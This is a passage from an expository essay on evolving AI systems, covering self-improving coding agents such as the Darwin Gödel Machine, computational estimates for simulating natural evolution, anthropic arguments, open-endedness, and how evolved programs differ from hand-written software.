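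After 80 cycles, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench score is based on 200 tasks, so chance alone would typically move it by about 3.5 percentage points. Picking the best of many agents exaggerates the gain somewhat, but cannot account for a 30-point rise.

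The evolved agents had acquired tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a specific piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and chose among them, and kept notes on what had already failed. A human programmer might have added any of these features. The changes also helped when researchers connected the evolved agent to other language models.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the two main parts of the design by removing each in turn. In one version, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in later agents did not improve how modifications were made. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. Both did worse than the full system. Without an archive, the system could not return to an earlier agent after a harmful change, so later agents had to work with it.

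Evolution changed the code around the language model, while the model's parameters and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. The scores come from the models of 2025. Later models have passed 50% on SWE-bench with much simpler code around them, which suggests that part of what evolution added compensated for weaknesses in the earlier model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had successors in 2026, including the Mendel Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. *Hyperagents* addresses the original design's assumption that getting better at a task also makes an agent better at rewriting itself. This holds for programming, because rewriting itself is also programming, but not for a task such as reviewing scientific papers. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes in one program, and can edit both. The system improved at tasks outside programming, and did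 better than versions without self-improvement or an archive. Some of its changes were to the improvement process, such as a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance, and these remained useful when the system moved to a different kind of task.

Agents are harder to score reliably than bin-packing rules, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Gideoni and colleagues found that selection can therefore favour agents that were lucky when scored. They evolved procedures for solving competition mathematics problems with a language model, scoring each procedure three times. The top-scoring procedures did much worse on new problems, where all of them did worse than a rule that takes the most common of several answers. When the researchers repeated the scoring ten times, ShinkaEvolve's procedure and the one from independent sampling were about equally good.

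### Selection and the pretrained model

Nearly all the knowledge in these systems comes from the language model. The model learned how to write a loop, what weight decay is and why bins with little space left are wasteful, or learned how to find such things out, through gradient training on an enormous body of human writing and code, not through selection. In the AlphaEvolve white paper, performance fell when the researchers used only a small model. Georgiev and colleagues found the same on the Nikodym problem, where a cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. On an easier problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one but cost less overall because each call was so much cheaper.

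Language models often propose changes that look sensible but do not work, and they cannot reliably identify the good ones. The evaluator does this by running the code. Even the simplest baseline, independent sampling, needs a score to pick the best sample. Inheritance lets the search go further than a single answer can, as the 15 successive edits behind the matrix result show. The evidence is weakest for the benefit of preferring fitter parents. Choosing parents at random did as well in many short runs, although keeping a varied archive clearly helped the Darwin Gödel Machine.

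The balance between the model's contribution and that of the evolutionary search can also depend on which model is used. Georgiev and colleagues saw that runs using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper, weaker one, perhaps because its odder suggestions kept the population varied. In AgenticEvolve, by contrast, the agents do more of the selecting themselves before the official test. As models improve, more of the search may take place while the model is proposing changes, a step that evolution once left to chance.

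None of these systems evolved intelligence from scratch. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to evolving an intelligent agent, but it began with a model that could already solve a fifth of the tasks.

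## Could evolution produce general intelligence?

Natural selection produced general intelligence in our ancestors by acting on random mutations. The case for evolving AGI starts from that fact. It also assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and that engineers will have enough computing power, or enough shortcuts, to repeat the part of the process that produced intelligence.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues more briefly that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people probably can too, within centuries. Evolution had no intelligence to work with, so people, who can plan ahead, should be faster. Chalmers notes that the argument could fail if evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is the most serious of these objections because it is compatible with everything biologists know about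 how evolution works.

Chalmers's argument leaves the method open. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in 1976, noting that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it. But people built aeroplanes without reproducing the evolution of flight. Shulman and Bostrom therefore separate two arguments. One treats evolution's success as a sign that intelligence is not extremely hard to produce, without specifying a method. The other, which matters more here, holds that running evolution on a fast computer would produce intelligence.

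Running variation and selection on a computer is easy, but classical genetic programming has produced only small programs this way, which suggests that the two are not sufficient for general intelligence. Natural evolution varied genomes, which tolerate random changes much better than code does. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's argument that the organisation of the genome was itself an early advance relevant to AI. If so, simulating selection alone leaves out something that took a long time to evolve.

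### How much computing evolution used

To estimate the computing power needed, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. They left out everything before nervous systems, since computers run on electricity and engineers do not have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ between them, and another factor of ten allows for all other animals. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution, in one year of computer time, takes a machine that performs

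10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c operations per second

where c is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second. The value of c depends on how much detail the simulation needs, which nobody knows.

| Model of a neuron | c | Speed needed to finish in a year (operations per second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating neurons in groups | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
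| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | about 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and Bostrom repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end seems to be a mistake, because their inputs give at least 10³⁴.

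Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. One estimate, the evolution anchor, assumes that training would take as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed. Cotra assumes the typical ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ operations per second. With about 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, that makes 10²⁵ operations per second. Neurons appeared about 600 million years (roughly 10¹⁶ seconds) ago, so the total is about 10⁴¹ operations.

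Cotra's figure is a total, so it should be compared with the last column of the table, and it is just below the lowest entry there. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 30 operations per second per neuron. The worms in Cotra's estimate also have, in total, about one-thirtieth as many neurons as the insects and other animals in Shulman and Bostrom's.

In their draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt started instead from the energy that Earth receives from the sun. They converted energy into operations at the efficiency of the human body or the human brain, and got upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations. The result depends heavily on how much of the sunlight is counted. If all of it had powered brains as efficient as ours, the total would be nearer 10⁴⁷, so the draft's figures are better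 treated as a second estimate than as a firm ceiling.

Grok 4, a 2025 language model, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, but growth has been uneven. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI shifting effort towards post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

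Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 200 trillion times the size of the Grok 4 run. If runs kept growing fivefold every year, they would close that gap in about 20 years, but much of the growth has come from companies spending more on each run, and they cannot keep multiplying their budgets for two decades. If the growth came only from cheaper hardware, at the rate of tenfold every 6.7 years that Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012, closing the gap would take about 96 years. Repeating natural evolution neuron by neuron is therefore out of reach, even with the lowest estimates.

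### Shortcuts

Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution, since natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a larger brain uses more energy and delays maturity, so its benefits may not outweigh its drawbacks. An animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of evolution involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. An engineer could score candidates directly on intelligence, set steadily harder tests, and intervene when the search got stuck.

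Cotra adds that wild populations were probably far larger than they needed to be, because food and space set their size. Survival is also a noisy measure of ability, because a clever animal can die in a flood. An engineer can reduce this noise by testing the same candidate many times.

The choice of which animals to count matters just as much. Before farming, there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, for a total of fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, compared with 10²⁵ for all animals. Someone who thinks insects contributed nothing to the search for human intelligence could divide the estimate for that period by ten million. But human ancestors evolved among other animals, which they ate, fled from and competed with, so leaving those animals out changes the problem evolution was solving.

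The assumption about computing power depends on how much all this would save, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Bostrom could not say, but they suggest that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of a little over 14 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations to the size of the Grok 4 run. A saving of 25 would leave 10¹⁶ operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in a day or so. Researchers have run much larger evolutionary searches than that without finding anything close to general intelligence, so if such savings exist, nobody knows how to get them.

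Cotra gave a 10% probability that the evolution anchor was about right for the methods of 2020, 80% that a lower estimate was, and 10% that even evolution's total computation would be too little. The lower estimates assume that engineers would train neural networks in roughly the way they already did. Her forecast therefore used evolution mainly as a high estimate of the computation needed to reach transformative AI by other means.

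### The cost of a world

The estimates so far cover only brains. Natural evolution also had a physical world to test them in, while an engineer has to simulate one or build robots. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that evolving robots in real time might take millions of years. De Garis's robot kitten project ran into this problem on a small scale.

The computation needed to simulate a world depends on how detailed the world must be for intelligence to evolve. If the world received as much computation as the brains, which Cotra estimates at 10²⁵ operations per second, each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10¹⁰, enough for fairly detailed physics. But the same computation divided among 10²¹ worms would be only 10⁴ each, which is very little for simulating the soil around a worm, its chemistry and everything that touches it. If each worm's surroundings needed 10¹¹ operations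 per second, the total over the whole of evolution would rise to 10⁴⁸ operations.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly and omit physical details such as weather. Chess and mathematics show that a world with almost no physics can still pose hard problems, but an agent that has evolved only in such worlds may be good only at those problems. Someone would have to supply a wide range of tasks for a general intelligence to evolve.

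### Observers and luck

Evolution produced human intelligence on Earth, but that does not show how often it would do so again. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, anyone asking how hard intelligence is to evolve would still live on a planet where it had happened. Because of this observation selection effect, Earth's single success is compatible with intelligence being either easy or almost impossible to evolve.

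If general intelligence is nearly impossible to evolve, evolving AGI would take correspondingly more computation. An engineer who had to simulate a million Earths to get one success would need a million times Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ floating-point operations.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

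Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers who actually exist. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms raises the probability of heads to 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. You would then start by thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, and learning your room number would make them equally likely.

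The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains many more observers like us. If you initially consider easy evolution and the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ case equally likely, the assumption makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. But the same reasoning turns even a small initial suspicion that the universe contains infinitely many people like us into certainty. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will find it objectionable to settle questions about the world with so little evidence.

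Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is almost no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Other facts about life on Earth can be informative if observers would not inevitably find them.

### Octopuses and crows

Every intelligent observer will find intelligence in its own line of descent, but not necessarily in others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and some tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, show abilities comparable to those of apes.

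This is good evidence that evolving a fairly clever animal from a simple nervous system does not take extraordinary luck. But it leaves two possibilities open. First, the common ancestor may already have had some rare, useful feature. Eyes evolved many times, but always with proteins and control genes inherited from a shared ancestor, and nervous systems, in Shulman and Bostrom's account, evolved only once. Second, the last stage, from crow or ape to human, may have been the hard one. No other living species has reached human intelligence, but this is weak evidence because the first species to get there could easily prevent others from following.

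New evidence on the first possibility has emerged since 2012. Artificial neural networks have units far simpler than living neurons, yet they were enough to build language models that can write programs and hold conversations. If biological neurons contain some improbable trick, those abilities do not seem to require it.

### The timing of evolution

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the date of our arrival is also evidence about how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. That time has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so it could be much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early in Earth's history, but we appeared late, with perhaps a billion years left before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably much longer, so most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

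The same model limits how many improbable steps there can have been. Call a step "hard" if it would be expected to take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime T, and suppose that n hard steps must happen in order. The chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that succeed at some point within T, the share that have succeeded by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and humans appeared with 1.1 billion left, t/T is 0.8. With three hard steps, 51% of the planets that complete them would do so as early as Earth did. With seven steps the share is 21%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom cite from the economist Robin Hanson. With 20 it is about 1%. If the model is right, a history with hundreds of hard steps is therefore very unlikely.

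Hard steps are also unlikely to fall close together. If there were seven and the last was completed only recently, the chance that any of the other six happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%. That period may still contain one hard step, and one could be enough to make an engineer fail. The model also doesn't account for bad luck that causes no delay. If most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that can never support human intelligence, and it crowds out better ones, the planets that avoided this would have a history that looks like ours.

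Carter's argument suggests that intelligence is rare, but the rare steps may have come before nervous systems, for instance at the origin of life, and engineers could skip those steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection weakens the argument from evolution without defeating it, and that computing power is the greater difficulty. Their evidence supports both conclusions, but the support is weaker for the last stage of human evolution than for the stages between worms and crows.

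### Evolving learners

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, too little to specify each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections. Evolution instead produced compact instructions for building a brain that learns, and the brain acquires most of what it knows during its lifetime. Someone who wanted to repeat evolution's achievement would therefore evolve systems that can learn, rather than trying to evolve the knowledge itself.

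In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed a research programme along these lines, which he called AI-generating algorithms. He described most researchers as looking for the components of intelligence one at a time and hoping to assemble them later. Clune proposed automating the whole search instead, with one search for network designs, another for learning algorithms, and a process that generates the environments in which agents learn. He argued that machine learning had repeatedly replaced hand-designed components with learned ones, and that the design of AI systems should eventually be learned too. He thought that either approach might reach general AI first and that far too few people were working on his.

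The third part is the least familiar. POET, a 2019 system that Clune built with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It began with flat ground, made altered copies of its courses, and kept the new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course had its own walker, trained with an evolution strategy, and the system regularly tested whether a walker from one course did better on another. Some of the resulting walkers could cross courses that walkers trained on those courses from the start could not. Skills learned on one course had helped on another, and nobody had planned the order in which they were learned.

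POET showed that an algorithm can generate its own sequence of training tasks, but it could only build courses from the gaps, stumps and slopes that people had chosen, so it could never have produced a task that required language or arithmetic. Clune recognised the need for a much richer space of environments, but nobody has shown how to search one from scratch with a reasonable amount of computation.

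Evolving learning algorithms also takes more computation than it first appears, because each candidate has to learn something before the system can score it. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32. The computation used to train Grok 4 would therefore be enough to simulate about 500 such lifetimes, a small population for a single generation. Clune's programme would have to test candidates on much smaller brains and much shorter lives, and rely on the winners still performing well when scaled up. The agents that rewrite their own code, which Clune also worked on, avoid most of this computation by starting with a trained language model.

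### The argument for open-endedness

POET never had a final course to reach. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a 2024 position paper that superhuman intelligence will require this kind of open-ended process. They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who sees a system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

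- For a fixed t, there are always later products that are harder to predict, so the system keeps producing something new.
- For a fixed T, the error falls as t increases, so the observer can learn from what the system has already produced.

A television showing static fails the second condition, because watching it for an hour does not help anyone predict the next pattern. A program that prints the same poem every day fails the first. Natural evolution and human science both seem to meet the two conditions, at least for human observers over the periods we know about.

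The argument from this definition to superhuman intelligence goes roughly as follows. A general superhuman system would have to keep making discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from. A model trained once on a fixed dataset will have nothing new to offer an observer who has studied it for long enough. So the system cannot rely on fixed data alone and must keep generating new data and learning from it.

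The conclusion is plausible, but it supports evolution less than it may seem to. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, counts as open-ended within its one game, and it improved by playing against itself and adjusting a neural network by gradient descent. Hughes and colleagues include both evolution and reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, among the ways to achieve open-endedness. They argue for a system that keeps generating new problems, whichever method it uses to learn from them.

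It also concerns superhuman intelligence, while AGI as defined here only has to match the human range. People have already recorded an enormous amount of what they know, and a system could learn much of it without discovering anything. AGI must also be able to learn new tasks, which suggests some continued learning, but a person can learn to drive without advancing human knowledge.

Another problem is that nobody has yet built an artificial evolutionary world that keeps producing important new forms as nature does. Tom Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying programs from the early 1990s, soon evolved parasites that used other programs' code to copy themselves, but the novelty later tapered off. Researchers still disagree about what was missing, so the term "open-endedness" mostly describes what natural evolution achieved, without explaining how to reproduce it.

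### Gradient training got there first

The most general AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained by gradient descent. In 2010, Chalmers listed machine learning and artificial evolution as separate possible routes to AI, and machine learning is the one that has worked. It has produced systems far more general than any that people have evolved from scratch. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that, on new tasks with checkable answers, public models could complete work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time.

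Cotra estimated that animal nervous systems together perform 10²⁵ operations per second. At that rate, Grok 4's training took about as much computation as 50 seconds of natural evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, finds that effective computing for AI, which accounts for both added hardware and better algorithms, had been growing nearly elevenfold a year. Cotra had expected less than fourfold growth, and the main error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. The review also finds that progress had come from scaling up the existing approach rather than from a new paradigm.

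Part of the reason is how much information each method gets from a test. In Dailey and colleagues' simplified model of evolution strategies, an update needs about one altered copy per parameter to make its sideways error as small as its useful step. A network with eight billion parameters would therefore need about eight billion trial runs for one update. Backpropagation calculates the exact slope for the same examples with roughly the computation of three runs. Fine-tuning evidently works despite a large sideways error, since 30 copies were enough in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, but training a large network from random parameters is much more demanding.

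The other reason is that language models learned from text written by people, whose intelligence had already evolved and whose ancestors had spent thousands of years accumulating knowledge. The 50-second comparison leaves all of that out. It shows that a machine can acquire a wide range of human abilities with relatively little computation when people supply the examples. An evolutionary process that started with random programs and no human data would face a much harder problem, and the success of language models gives little indication of how much harder.

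Language models strongly support the broader argument that intelligence is not extremely hard for engineers to produce. They are much better evidence than the existence of humans, because no observation selection effect guaranteed that we would see them. They do not support the narrower argument that running evolution on computers will produce AGI, which still depends on unknown computational savings of many orders of magnitude. Companies now have little practical reason to look for those savings, because they can build more capable systems by improving gradient training, which already works.

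Evolving AGI from scratch remains possible in principle, since nature did something similar and no evidence suggests that the process requires living cells. But this approach is now unlikely to produce the first AGI. Evolution is more likely to contribute where there is no gradient to follow, such as in choosing a network's design, inventing a learning rule or rewriting the code around a language model. If ordinary training does not fix weaknesses such as GPT-5's failure to store new long-term memories, a search over learning algorithms might, but most of the system's abilities would still have come from gradient training.

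## How evolved systems differ from hand-written software

A designer has less control over an evolved program than over a written one, so the common claim that a computer only does what its programmers tell it to do is not true in every sense. The idea goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

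### Lovelace's objection

The remark could mean that a machine only carries out its instructions, which is as true of evolved programs as of written ones. A processor runs an evolved sorting routine one instruction at a time, and chance plays a part only earlier, in the search that produced the instructions. But people often take the remark to mean that a machine does only what its author foresaw. This is false of an evolved program, because nobody planned its steps.

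Lovelace hoped the Analytical Engine would settle calculations that people kept getting wrong. Three astronomers had worked out about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the moon's motion, and their results agreed exactly on only 101 of them. She noted that nobody would need to know the right answers beforehand, provided somebody knew the series of operations to go through. Hand-written software normally meets this condition, but evolved software does not.

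Turing (1950) replied to a version of the objection which says that machines can never take us by surprise. He wrote that they often surprised him, usually because he had guessed at a result instead of calculating it. He thought that people who deny this assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a new number. Even a short, deliberately written program can therefore be unpredictable to people who see only its behaviour.

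Turing described a machine whose maker would not know the procedure it followed. He estimated that writing a program to imitate an adult mind might take sixty people fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. He suggested instead building a simpler "child" machine and teaching it, then trying other designs to see which learned better. He compared this process to mutation and natural selection, but expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it, instead of waiting for a random one. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

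In *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!* (2018), the engineer Robert Marks rejects the claim in his title and defends Lovelace against the collection of surprising results that Lehman, Clune and colleagues had published. In his own work, Marks had evolved the behaviour of simulated prey, called Dweebs, to keep their swarm alive as long as possible. The predators ended up chasing one Dweeb in circles while the rest huddled in a corner, and when it died another took its place. Nobody had expected this self-sacrifice, but Marks says it was one of the possible solutions that the programmers had built in. He thinks a program is creative only if it passes Selmer Bringsjord's Lovelace test, which requires it to do something its programmers cannot explain.

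A search can only return a candidate from the set it searches, but that set may be enormous. The corner of the chip that Thompson used had about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations, and he no more built in the successful one than a typewriter's manufacturer builds in the novels typed on it. The Lovelace test has a similar ambiguity. Marks can account for the sacrificed Dweebs by describing the search that produced the strategy, but that does not explain how an evolved program will behave in a new situation. He may be right that no program is creative, but a designer needs foresight to have control, and in this case the programmers did not foresee the strategy.

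Hand-written programs can also do things their programmers could not have predicted. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, gives the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have listed a good move for every position, and a program limited to moves they thought of would have played no better than they did. They gave up the ability to predict its individual moves, but had good reason to expect the moves to lead towards a win because they had designed it to compare moves by their consequences. By contrast, someone who evolves a program may know that it scored well without knowing what procedure it follows or what that procedure is for.

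### Hillis's sorting programs

In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), the computer designer Daniel Hillis describes evolving programs that put words in alphabetical order. The computer started with perhaps a hundred million random sequences of instructions and bred from the 10% that came closest to sorting correctly. After many generations, the process produced a program that sorted perfectly and was more efficient than any Hillis could have written, but he could not explain how it worked.

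In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, an interview recorded in 2016, Hillis recalls that he could see every line of code in an evolved sorting program but could not explain why those instructions should sort numbers. He compares the program to the nervous system of a roundworm, which has only a few hundred neurons. Biologists know every neuron and how it is connected, yet they cannot explain how the whole system works. Hillis suspects that people understand things by turning them into chains of cause and effect, and that some things are too complicated to explain that way.

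Hillis still tended to trust evolved programs, because he had tested the sorting program and it descended from a long line of programs that had survived by sorting well. He answered the worry that nobody would want an inexplicable program flying an aeroplane by saying that passengers already trust a human pilot, whose brain is also inexplicable and a product of evolution. He had less confidence in the aeroplane, which many clever engineers had designed very precisely. He recalled that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, on a flight with him, found a card boasting that the plane's hundreds of thousands of tiny parts all worked together, and asked whether that made Hillis feel confident.

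The comparison with a pilot leaves out most of the reasons for trusting one. Pilots train for years, pass examinations and fly under supervision. They are also human, and the people who judge them have a lifetime's experience of how humans behave when tired or frightened. Nobody has comparable experience of a newly evolved program. Sorting is also an unusually safe task, because a short, ordinary program can check whether each list is in order before anyone uses it. With an aeroplane's controller, people may discover a mistake only when it is too late to correct. Hillis's argument still shows that people can reasonably trust something they cannot explain, if they have enough other evidence.

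### Reasons, modules and abstractions

A programmer who writes a sorting routine can explain why each line is there, such as to compare two items or to stop the loop at the end of the list. In an evolved program, often the only available reason for a line is that programs containing it scored well. Some lines lack even that justification, because useless code can survive alongside useful code. Reasons matter most when somebody has to change the program. An engineer who knows why a line is there can work out what might break without it, while someone working on an evolved program has to remove the line and test the result.

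Turing argued that a teacher who relies only on rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted other ways to communicate, such as giving the machine orders in a symbolic language. A classical fitness function has no such channel, so the designer's reasons for preferring one kind of program affect the search only through the score.

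Written systems are also easier to divide into parts. Hillis describes how engineers building a thinking machine would assign one team to vision and another to grammar, and how the vision team would hand depth perception to a smaller group. Before starting work, the teams would agree on interfaces, which specify what each part receives and returns. An engineer can then use a part without knowing how it works inside. Evolution does not require such interfaces, and a mutation that makes two parts depend on each other survives if it raises the score. Designers can encourage modules, as Koza did with automatically defined functions, but evolved functions do not necessarily do jobs that a person would recognise.

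Analysis can answer some questions about an evolved system even when the system has no clear parts. Thompson's tone discriminator returns to the same stable state every time its input goes high, so it is very unlikely to work normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, a problem that a short fitness test would miss. Engineers established this without fully understanding how the circuit measured time.

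Engineers also rely on abstractions, simplified descriptions that are safe to use as long as everyone follows certain rules. Thompson's circuit broke the rules of digital design, so a description in zeros and ones could not explain it. Evolved software has less freedom because the processor enforces the rules of its language, but it can still break the conventions that help people read code. The formula Spector's search found in generation 12 relied on division by zero returning 1, a rule designers had added only to stop programs from crashing.

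### New inputs and new machines

A programmer who needs to find greatest common divisors can use Euclid's method, which mathematicians have proved correct for every pair of whole numbers. The programmer may still make a typing mistake, but has a reason to expect the right answer for untested numbers. The only evidence that PushGP's programs for the same problem worked was their performance on the training cases, and many that passed every case failed on new ones. Turing expected something similar of his learning machine, and remarked that learned processes never give completely certain results.

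The difference is smaller when nobody has a theory of the task. A programmer who writes rules for recognising spam is also guessing from examples, and those rules may fail on next year's messages. There is more reason to expect a hand-written program to work in new situations only if the author's reasons still apply there.

Portability is mainly a problem for evolved hardware. An evolved Python program runs on any computer that runs Python, whereas Whitley's evolved oscillator failed on three other chips of the same model. Continuing evolution on the new device can sometimes fix this. Lukáš Sekanina's *Evolvable Hardware* describes experiments at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which evolution restored simple circuits that had stopped working because of faults, radiation or temperatures between −196 °C and 320 °C. Another evolvable chip controlled an artificial hand by reading electrical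 signals from the user's muscles. People usually needed almost a month to learn to use a hand with a fixed controller, but only a few minutes with the evolvable chip, because it adapted to them. In such cases the circuit's fit to one person or device is useful, but each copy may end up different, so engineers have to test each one separately.

### How software tolerates random changes

Hand-written software can tolerate many random changes to its code, so it differs from evolved systems in this respect less than its reputation for fragility suggests. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 hand-written programs. They called a change neutral if the program still compiled and passed all its tests. On average, 36.8% of the changes were neutral, and at least 21.2% were neutral in every program.

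Weak tests might have missed the damage. To reduce this risk, the researchers changed only code that the tests ran and compared programs with very different tests.

| Programs | Tests | Average share of neutral changes |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting algorithms | 10 tests that together run every statement | 26.7% |
| Four programs from a software-testing collection | 1,608 to 13,494 tests each, running 82% to 96% of statements | 29.8% |
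| Fourteen programs from real projects | 5 to 360 tests each, running 38% of statements on average | 43.7% |

The figure is highest where the tests are weakest, so it probably includes some undetected damage, since a test can run a line without checking what the line did. The sorting results are more convincing. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand, and all were still correct. Twelve only changed the spacing of the output, ten changed internal values that made no difference to the result, and six did unnecessary work. About a quarter is therefore a safer estimate than a third for how often a random change does no harm.

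Such changes can accumulate if something removes the harmful ones. If 26% of changes are neutral and each is independent of the others, a program would survive ten random changes in a row about once in 700,000 attempts. Schulte and colleagues tested a sorting program of 175 machine-level instructions after every change and kept only the variants that passed, building up 250 neutral changes. The resulting programs tolerated further changes better than the original did, even when the researchers kept them from growing longer.

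Tolerance of random change therefore does not distinguish evolved systems from hand-written ones, although mutation and selection can increase it. After 250 random changes in the experiment, the program still sorted lists, but its original author could no longer explain all of its instructions. Selection had preserved what the tests measured, which did not include whether anyone could follow the code.

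Variants that pass the same tests can also differ in important ways. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs, left out the tests that would have revealed them, and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed the withheld test, apparently having repaired a bug that the search had no test for. The remaining tests could not have distinguished these helpful changes from harmful ones.

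### Does an evolved device compute?

Engineers can say which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1 on every wire in an ordinary adding circuit. Under this mapping, the circuit's physical changes follow the steps of addition. The mapping exists because the engineers started with an abstract description of addition and built the circuit to match it. A circuit that evolves on a real chip isn't built from such a description. The fitness function specifies how to read its inputs and outputs, but not what happens in between.

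Sekanina argues that whether an evolved device computes depends on the definition of computing. If computing only requires digital inputs and outputs whose meanings are fixed in advance, then it does. But philosophers such as Jack Copeland also require the symbols inside the device to have a consistent meaning throughout the process, specified beforehand. By that standard, an evolved device is not a computing mechanism. Sekanina compares three kinds of device.

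| | Processor | Brain | Evolved device |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can read its inputs and outputs as a computation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is a computing mechanism | Yes | Unsure | Unsure |
| An abstract model existed before the device | Yes | No | No |
| Someone specified the required behaviour beforehand | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineers can design and build it | Yes | No | Yes |

*Evolved Computing Devices and the Implementation Problem* (2007) concludes that evolved devices are not computing mechanisms as commonly understood. This seems too strong if the only problem is that nobody knows the mapping from physical states to computational ones. Someone might discover it later, and engineers did work out much of how Thompson's circuit produces its output. The stricter definition avoids this objection by requiring the mapping to exist before the device, but then two physically identical circuits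 could differ in whether they compute, just because an engineer designed one and a search produced the other.

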